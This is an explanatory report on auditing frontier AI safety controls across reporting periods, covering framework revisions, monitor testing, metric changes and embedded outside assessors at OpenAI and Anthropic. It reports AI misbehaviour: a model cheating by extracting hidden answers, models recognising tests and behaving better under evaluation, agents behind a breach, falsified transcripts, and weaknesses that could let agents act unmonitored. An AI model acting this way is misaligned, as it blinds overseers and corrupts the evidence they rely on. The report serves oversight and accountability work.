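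If a reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. During that time, customers could be using a model whose main evidence of safety no longer holds. A period report should therefore name the reference model for each result the developer carries over and give the date of the original test.

### Disclosure and certificates that lapse

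When a developer can't retest immediately, it can at least tell people what changed. Financial auditors use bridge letters and roll-forward testing to cover short gaps, but these work best when little has changed. The EU code requires a model report to include the information the regulator needs to understand material changes in risk, such as a chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra is a good public example because it came out on release day and included unflattering results.

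Disclosure has its own weakness, because readers learn about a change without learning its effect. A bank that read about Astra's monitorability would know to be more careful but couldn't work out how many harmful actions a monitor would miss in the bank's own systems.

Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, in which each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safeguard settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Customers could then see, for example, that a clean result from March no longer applied in June.

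Aviation has certificates like this, and a company must apply for an amended approval if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But airlines change less often than AI systems do. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new AI certification, and they warn auditors against overreacting. If the threshold is low, a developer that updates its filters every week might never hold a valid certificate, but if it is high, the certificate could stay in place while the filters get steadily worse.

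### Can software do the auditing?

With continuous auditing, such as comparing agent runs with monitored runs each day, an auditor doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled visit. Gomez and colleagues also expect it to take less staff time, since software can collect logs without anyone requesting them. They think it best suits the systems around a model, such as logging and monitoring.

The audit software can fail as well. The update that disconnected the monitor might also have disconnected the daily comparison, and readers could mistake an empty report for one that found no problems. Gomez and colleagues mention a possible "infinite regress", in which each automated check needs another to check it. In practice, a person could disconnect the monitor on purpose once a month and see whether an alarm goes off.

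Continuous auditing can also give false reassurance when the model changes. Suppose the software tests the monitor every night on the same 200 recorded cases of misbehaviour, all from the previous model, and the monitor catches 190 of them each time. If the new model writes less about its plans, the score will stay at 95% while the monitor catches less of the new model's misbehaviour. The developer needs to add new cases from each new model, and an auditor should check when it last did so.

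### How often should each control be audited?

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing each kind of control as often as its subject changes. Governance, safety culture, release rules and general security would get a thorough review once or twice a year. Each new training run, release or incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as filter settings and users' behaviour.

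Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for companies' internal auditors. They recommend yearly audits for governance and stable systems, and audits every three or six months for models and the fastest-changing systems when the stakes justify it. They note that audits this frequent are rare even in other high-risk industries, because a formal audit often takes several weeks and pulls staff away from their work. Those staff may include the engineers who maintain the safeguards.

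One proposal for handling surprises is a rapid review that takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance. Even this is slow for AI. If a new model comes out every 110 days, a review that starts on release day could take up 38% to 51% of the time before the next release.

The proposal is sensible, but governance may be less stable than it looks. Gomez and colleagues point out that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that such growth can create new teams that depart from established processes. A yearly audit could easily miss a team that worked for six months before learning the release rules. Brundage and colleagues also accept that the speed of change shouldn't be the only consideration. A rarely changed control that protects against a catastrophe may deserve more attention than a spam filter that changes every day.

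### Would it be better to audit the company?

Since models change often, auditors could concentrate on the company's rules and habits. For example, a rule that staff must retest the monitor before releasing a new model can apply to models that don't exist yet. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive kind, with the longest-lasting findings. Brundage and colleagues also argue for examining the whole company, because models can cause harm without ever reaching the public, and a test of one component can mislead people about the rest.

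However, a company can have good written rules and still be poorly protected. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit-reporting company Equifax, which suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented lists of risks and procedures for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known weaknesses in its software that it hadn't fixed.

A company that follows all its rules can still get different results from different models. Staff might run the same monitor on every action by Sol and Astra, but catch less with Astra. A team that can read 200 alerts a day could keep up with one model and fall behind with the next.

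An audit of company-level controls gives good evidence of whether a developer notices and responds to changes, but weak evidence of how much harm its safeguards catch. Auditors need to know both, but they can save effort by making the developer's control over changes a main subject of the audit, because there are far fewer changes to check than monitored tasks. An agent might carry out 36.5 million tasks in a year, while its developer makes 40 important changes to the model, tools, safeguards and access. The auditor could check that all 40 had the required retest and approval, and search the deployment logs for changes that skipped the process. The auditor would still need a new detection rate for the monitor with each new model.

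## Can one period's report be compared with the next?

Suppose a developer reports that its monitor caught 90% of planted cases from January to June and 95% from July to December. Both figures could be accurate even if the monitor got worse. The developer might have planted easier cases, left out a troublesome group of agents, or tested agents that behaved well because they recognised the test. It might also have lowered its target from 97% to 93%, so that it passed with a score that would have failed in the first half. New models make comparisons harder, but these changes can all happen while the model stays the same.

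### What did Anthropic promise before and after February 2026?

Safety frameworks often supply the criteria for judging a developer's controls, so the same conduct can fail under one framework and pass under its replacement. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced an older version whose promises were firmer.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
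|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic wouldn't train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did | Anthropic sets out its own plans, plus recommendations for the industry that it can't commit to following alone |
| Delaying a highly capable model | Required if safeguards weren't adequate | Required if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
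| Planned improvements | Some were conditions for going ahead | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Risk Reports | Not required | Every three to six months |

Suppose Anthropic had a highly capable model in 2025 whose safeguards weren't ready. It would have had to hold the model back to comply. In the same position in late 2026, with a less careful competitor close behind, it could release the model, explain its reasons in a Risk Report and still comply. An auditor who checked only compliance would give Anthropic a clean result in both years.

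Anthropic still commits to keeping its protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they were before the change, so an auditor could compare them before and after. Version 3.0 also requires more disclosure. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

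Anthropic gives three main reasons for the revision. The first is that its capability thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are out before the results arrive. The second reason is an anti-regulatory political climate. The third is that one company may be unable to build some safeguards alone, and here Anthropic quotes the research organisation RAND's view that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

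Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safety levels so they were easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's spirit. That was better for anyone comparing reports, because an easier standard under the same name would have been much harder to notice. Critics still see a serious loss, and thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it considers reasonable.

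### Which models does each report cover?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth revision in less than five months. Even small revisions can affect comparisons between reports. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover every model that was public when it came out, so the August report would have had to cover Claude Opus 5. A later rule on coverage dates let Anthropic leave that model out.

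The new rule is reasonable, since nobody can finish a long report on the day a model comes out. But readers may wrongly assume that the second report, like the first, covers every public model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. If Anthropic had judged a model to be below one of these thresholds in both reports, the two judgments would have used different versions of the threshold.

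### OpenAI's practice moved before its framework did

OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but the new version left open the possibility of releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's reason, given in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is that safety will depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models become more capable.

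A rule that depends on what rivals do can change in effect without anyone editing it. OpenAI could apply the same text in March and September but face a looser limit in September because a competitor had released something in June.

After its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that developing and testing models internally was becoming riskier, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the plan as a rewrite of the company's main security document.

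OpenAI changed its practices before it had finished a framework to codify them. It required stronger isolation for code that models write, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still rated Astra under the existing framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases (structured arguments about risk, backed by evidence) and required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage.

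A report that covered only compliance with the written framework could miss all of this tightening. If OpenAI puts the stricter practices into a new framework, its first report under that framework might list more breaches than the last one under the old, even if its staff were more careful.

### How did METR's figures fall by 20%?

Changing a test can also make results hard to compare across periods. METR's measurements of AI capability are a good example because METR publishes its methods and corrections. Its best-known measure, a model's 50% time horizon, is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. This measures what a model can do, not whether a safety control works, but a developer that tested its monitor over several years would run into the same problems.

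METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths, then finding the length at which the curve falls to 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Until 3 March 2026, the calculation penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat (METR, 2026). For strong models, the flatter curve reached 50% at a longer task length. Fixing the mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

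As an invented example, suppose METR had published a time horizon of 10 hours for one model in February and the same for another in April. The published figures would show no progress, but if the correction lowered the February figure to 8 hours, the April model's time horizon would be 25% longer than the February model's.

A summary figure can even fall when the underlying results improve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks had made METR's fitted curve steeper. So a developer should publish both the summary figure and the results behind it.

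### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
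|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, though the model and its answers are the same. The middle figure is especially uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

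Tests of safety controls involve similar choices. Suppose a developer plants 100 harmful cases. The monitor catches 70 and misses 20, and in the other 10 the agent breaks the test software, so nobody can tell what the monitor would have done. The detection rate is 70% if the developer counts those 10 as misses, 78% if it leaves them out, and 80% if it counts them as caught. A developer that switched from the first rule to the second could report an eight-percentage-point improvement without changing the monitor.

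### When models recognise the test

A developer can repeat the same test and still get a misleading trend if its models get better at recognising it. GPT-5.5 seemed to suspect it was being tested in 52% of samples from Apollo Research's test. That figure includes only suspicions the model wrote down, and they may not have changed its behaviour. But a change in the figure from one report to the next could seriously distort the comparison.

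Take an invented agent that misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

Suppose its successor behaves identically in each kind of situation but recognises 80% of tests:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The second report would show misbehaviour falling by more than half, while customers would see no change.

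The developer can publish the recognition rate beside each result, and give separate results for runs with no sign of recognition. In this example, the result for those runs would be 10% both times. The method is less reliable if a model can recognise a test without writing that down, which is a particular worry with models that reveal less of their reasoning.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of the testing environment. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring in one respect because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its August risk assessment, that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

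### What do accountants do when a method changes?

A company can raise its reported profit without selling more by valuing its inventory differently. Accounting rules therefore generally require companies to use the same methods from year to year. A company that changes a method must disclose the change and its effect, and it normally recalculates the earlier figures shown for comparison. Companies also restate past figures to correct material errors.

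A revised estimate, by contrast, changes only current and later accounts. If a company learns that its lorries will last eight years instead of ten, it leaves last year's accounts alone. Similarly, if attackers invent a new way past a filter in August, the developer needn't lower the filter's score for January. But if staff discover that they mislabelled January's test cases, they should correct January's score.

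To make reports comparable, a developer can run each version of its monitor on the same set of reference cases, such as 200 recorded examples of misbehaviour. If the score falls from 95% to 85%, a change in the cases can't be the reason. A rise is harder to interpret, because engineers may have adjusted the monitor to suit those cases. The developer should keep the set private and compare the results with those on new cases.

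METR made a similar check on its own test tasks, about 15% of which are public. When it left out the public tasks, most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

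When a developer has to replace a test, it can run the old and new ones side by side for at least one period. Suppose a monitor scores 90% on the old test in the first half of the year, then 92% on the old test and 80% on a harder new one in the second half. Readers can see that the monitor improved slightly on the old cases, and that the fall from 90% to 80% comes from the change of test.

METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. It still offers the original series, which runs to November 2025, alongside the new one. The larger collection gave more precise results. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

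The developer can also recalculate past results, but only if it kept the necessary records. It might rescore old tests under a new counting rule, or run a new monitor on stored transcripts. METR makes its data and code public, so outsiders can recalculate its results themselves. The developer should leave the original figure visible beside the new one, with the date and reason for the change, because customers made decisions using the original.

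These methods can work for promises as well as tests. In the first report after a framework changes, an auditor could state whether the developer met the new framework and whether it would have met the old one. In the example of the highly capable Anthropic model, the auditor would report that the company met the new framework but would not have met the old one, so readers would know that it had complied because its promise had changed.

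Developers should at least make old promises easy to find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. Anthropic also publishes past versions of its scaling policy, with marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3. It offers none for version 3.0, the largest change, perhaps because it rewrote so much of the text. Readers have to use the changelog or compare version 3.0 with the previous version themselves.

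### Do more incidents mean more failures?

Incident counts are hard to compare between periods because a rise can have several causes. In a hypothetical case, a developer finds 30 harmful actions by its agents in the first half of the year and 60 in the second.

| Period and explanation | Tasks | Harmful actions | Share detected | Incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 10 million | 100 | 30% | 30 |
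| July to December, if agents misbehaved more often | 10 million | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| July to December, if customers used agents more | 20 million | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| July to December, if the monitor improved | 10 million | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| July to December, if the monitor improved and agents behaved better | 10 million | 80 | 75% | 60 |

The developer could rule out some of these explanations by publishing the number of tasks and an estimate of the share of incidents it detected. It should report the total number of incidents as well as the rate per task, because if use doubles and the rate stays the same, agents may do twice as much harm.

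OpenAI's counts for 2026 will need the same careful comparison. Before August, its monitoring didn't cover all the training and other runs in which models used tools. By November, it was monitoring every internal deployment that used them. OpenAI would therefore probably find more incidents in the second half of the year even if its agents behaved as before. It could help readers by stating how many of those incidents its earlier monitoring would have caught. If the developer in the example found that its old monitor would have caught 30 of the 60 incidents, better detection would explain the whole increase.

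A developer shouldn't be able to claim credit whether reported incidents rise or fall, by attributing a rise to better detection and a fall to better behaviour. An auditor can test either claim using an estimate of the detection rate from planted cases, made before anyone knows the incident count.

Late discoveries also distort the comparison. Suppose the developer searches its old records in December and finds 12 more incidents from the first half of the year, much as Anthropic discovered in August an incident from January. The developer should restate the first-half count from 30 to 42. But comparing 42 with the second-half count of 60 would be unfair, because the developer has had six more months to find incidents from the first half. To allow a fair comparison, it should also publish how many incidents it knew of one month after each period ended.

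## What have outside assessors been able to check inside the developers?

Most of the tests described so far need records that only the developer has, such as server logs, old versions of a monitor or a list of recent changes. Until 2026, outside assessors rarely saw such records. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but they often tested a nearly finished model shortly before release.

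Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests like that could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also points out that risk depends partly on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Nobody can learn about those procedures from the model's answers. Apollo hoped to be hired for this kind of work, but the breach supports its argument.

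In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to take on embedded assessors. These are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers could tell how much an auditor had seen before reaching a conclusion. Each level gives the auditor all the access of the level below, plus more.

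| Level | Length of the work | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | When feasible, and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | In three weeks, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now; $300,000–600,000 |
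| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; past incidents; interviews across several teams | We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule for this deployment | Problems in anything not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment; about $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models; authority to examine any system or decision | We can see all major training runs, and none above the agreed size went undisclosed | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
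| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade us | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. If the estimates are roughly right, an AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as Illinois's maximum fine for a first failure to have an audit.

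"Frontier AI Auditing", a paper published in January 2026, rated the best existing outside assessments at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1). It recommended that level as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some other industries wouldn't call AAL-1 an audit, because the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust.

The table shows how long the auditor works, which can differ from the reporting period. An accountant can spend five weeks testing samples from the whole of the previous year, but an AI assessor can spend that long testing the current monitor and learn nothing about how it ran last August. An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss the monitor's 15-day outage, because a model's answers don't show whether the model was being monitored. An AAL-2 auditor might find it if the log samples included those days or the developer had recorded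 the incident.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitors

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA, each sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, which was much more access than most outside testers had been given. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

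Outside assessors found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system, including one that could have let agents act without being monitored. OpenAI had built and run the system to protect itself, so it badly needed this information.

The results are harder for outside readers to use because they describe an older version of the system. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring while they worked. METR and Redwood announced their findings on 22 October, 93 days after the assessment date.

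A weakness also differs from an exception, because it shows that an agent could have escaped the monitor, but not whether any agent did or on how many days. Counting exceptions would have required records from a stated period.

OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. A short return visit to repeat the same attacks could have shown whether the fixes worked, much as US auditors can confirm that a company has repaired a material weakness.

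OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the two organizations couldn't independently disclose the redactions. A short summary may have been sensible, because nobody should publish working instructions for getting past a monitor. But readers can't tell whether the summary leaves out only such details or also an embarrassing conclusion.

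### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site, but they spent six, over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so a two-day investigation would have relied on a less complete record.

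Even with the fuller transcripts, three people couldn't read everything, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Some of the investigation's figures, such as its estimate of how many transcripts showed signs of falsification, may therefore be less reliable than they look.

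The investigation was still valuable, because outsiders established much more about what had happened than OpenAI had revealed in its first account. But they had set out to explain one incident over three days in July, so customers can't tell from their findings whether OpenAI's controls worked in May or June.

### What will the four OpenAI pilots examine?

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. The table compares the agreements' terms. It draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on thezvi, who quotes from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements.

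| Assessor | Length | Scope | Access | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
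| METR | None reported | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitors, awaits agreement | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No specific terms reported |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI may redact non-public information; nothing public about internal-only models |
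| Goodfire | None reported | Analysing models' internal workings during training, to find and fix problems | Internal models and systems | Goodfire will publish findings as work progresses, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's pilot comes closest to a period report. One of the four claims it will assess is about the past, namely that models haven't tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed evaluation periods. If Apollo publishes the dates of those periods, readers will know which months its conclusion covers.

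But the claim is about how the models behaved, so it could be true even if a monitor was broken for half the period. Another of Apollo's claims, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt, is about how well detection would work. Neither claim would show that the monitors ran every day.

METR's second study, of the monitors, could be more useful for that question, but in November the agreement for it was only preliminary and its scope was not settled. The first study is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR will see monitoring records from one training run, so it might notice if monitoring lapsed during that run, but not during others.

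Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. This could reveal that OpenAI's own results are too reassuring, which every later auditor would need to know. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that none addresses what he considers an evaluator's primary job, which is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He is right about the announced scopes. That is also the question that auditors in Illinois will have to answer from 2028, so the pilots will give OpenAI less practice for those audits than one might expect.

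### How far has Anthropic kept its pledge?

Anthropic has gone further with one assessor, METR. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, though it can require narrow redactions.

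Because the description of METR's access mentions practices, METR could report on whether staff followed a procedure as well as on what a model can do. The actual access may be narrower, and so far the description comes mostly from Anthropic.

Other assessors get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- At the first, assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
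- At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- METR is at the third, which combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to those of the second.

SecureBio, the biology nonprofit, is in the first tier. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is another early partner, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic has largely kept its pledge in METR's case, but an assessor that must ask permission to publish falls well short of what Amodei promised.

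Anthropic had let METR examine parts of its work before the pledge. To review the 2025 pilot risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. According to its website, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It also published the results of a three-week exercise in which one staff member attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

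METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found its conclusion poorly supported. The section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as an internal survey of how staff used models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public report.

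The scope of these reviews limited what they could find. When METR published its two studies in March, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had been off on its contractor platforms for about ten months. Neither study was about those filters, so even flawless work by METR wouldn't have discovered that they were off. A reader who saw that outsiders had tested Anthropic's monitoring could easily have felt more reassured than was justified.

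Anthropic published its August Risk Report without an outside review, but SecureBio later began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio had published a pilot review of the previous report.

### Is any of this an opinion over a period?

None of the completed work is an auditor's opinion that controls worked between two dates.

| Work | What it covers | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
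| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | The system on and before 21 July 2026 | Finding as of a date |
| METR and Redwood's breach investigation | One incident in July 2026 | Finding about a dated event |
| METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring | Some systems, during three weeks | Finding as of a date |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The arguments and evidence in each report | Finding as of a date |
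| SecureBio's review of the August report | One chapter, with a coverage date of 15 July 2026 | Finding as of a date |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Several developers, February to March 2026 | Finding as of a date, meant to recur |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Risk assessments from October 2026 | Research without an audit conclusion |
| Apollo Research's pilot | Four claims about OpenAI's models and safeguards | Research without an audit conclusion; one claim could cover a period |
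| METR's pilot at OpenAI | One training run | Research without an audit conclusion |
| Transluce's pilot | OpenAI's alignment tests | Research without an audit conclusion |
| Goodfire's pilot | Training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own use | Research without an audit conclusion |

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk at each participating developer as a whole. The developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI, but they decided which of that information METR could disclose. The report has the title of a period report, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, as a period report requires, instead of waiting for new releases. However, METR did not test whether each control had operated throughout the two months.

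Researchers would say, fairly, that these assessments were never meant to produce an audit opinion. An assessor looking for unknown weaknesses needs the freedom to follow a surprising result, while an auditor has to test agreed criteria consistently. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) tries to combine the two by having assessors verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. If developers added dates and controls to those claims, the same method could produce a report covering a set period.

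Some of this work has moved past AAL-1 on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues. METR's access at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, and it falls short of AAL-3 because METR can't examine model architecture. Apollo's pilot lasts long enough for AAL-2. But AAL-2 also calls for interviews across several teams and records of how the company makes decisions, which the pilot's announced terms don't clearly provide.

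### Who pays?

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace.

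Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work. That work could still make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat Goodfire's findings as an independent check.

Assessors who refuse a developer's money still face pressure, because they need the developer to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood, which have a strong reputation for independence, have been unusually frank about this pressure. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood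 by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

Ordinary audit rules would be difficult to apply to AI assessors. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and audit firms not to depend on any one client for a material share of revenue. Other industries typically set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. If an AI assessor's only clients were the six signatories of the White House Accord, and each paid the same amount, each would supply about 17% of its fees and the assessor would exceed the limit with all six. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would not have this problem.

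Brundage and colleagues would prefer that auditors not depend on payment from the companies they audit. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require funding from other sources. This would reduce the pressure a developer can apply through fees, but the developer could still pressure an assessor by limiting its access, unless the law entitled the assessor to that access, as the Illinois law does for auditors.

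### Who chooses the people?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own assessors. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such vetting is normal for people who will handle secrets, but a company could also use it to keep out its toughest critics.

The choice of interviewees may matter more. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If an unauthorised employee contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An engineer who knows that someone switched off a monitor might not want to tell Apollo if OpenAI has to be involved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues that employees help assessors find what they have missed.

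Recent events may make employees even more cautious. thezvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three say the pilots' structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things, though they are in a dispute with their former employer. The public doesn't know enough to judge the dismissals, but employees could decide that talking to an assessor is risky without knowing who was right.

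In a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, evaluators ask for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. METR has separately asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

### Who decides what gets published?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should be editorially independent. Two unnamed people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

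Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to approve reports from new evaluators. The Indian Express also quotes OpenAI as saying it doesn't seek approval over the full text. OpenAI said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The earlier monitoring review by METR and Redwood had stricter terms.

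The developers have good reasons to want some control. Anthropic argues that some details could help malicious actors and that others, such as information about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI also both worry that assessors could carry secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. If this applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the company it didn't choose would lose an assessor that few others could replace.

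A description of how a monitor works may help an attacker, but readers may also need it to judge whether the monitor is effective. The pilots handle this conflict in different ways. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions seriously affected its findings, and will report what extra access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

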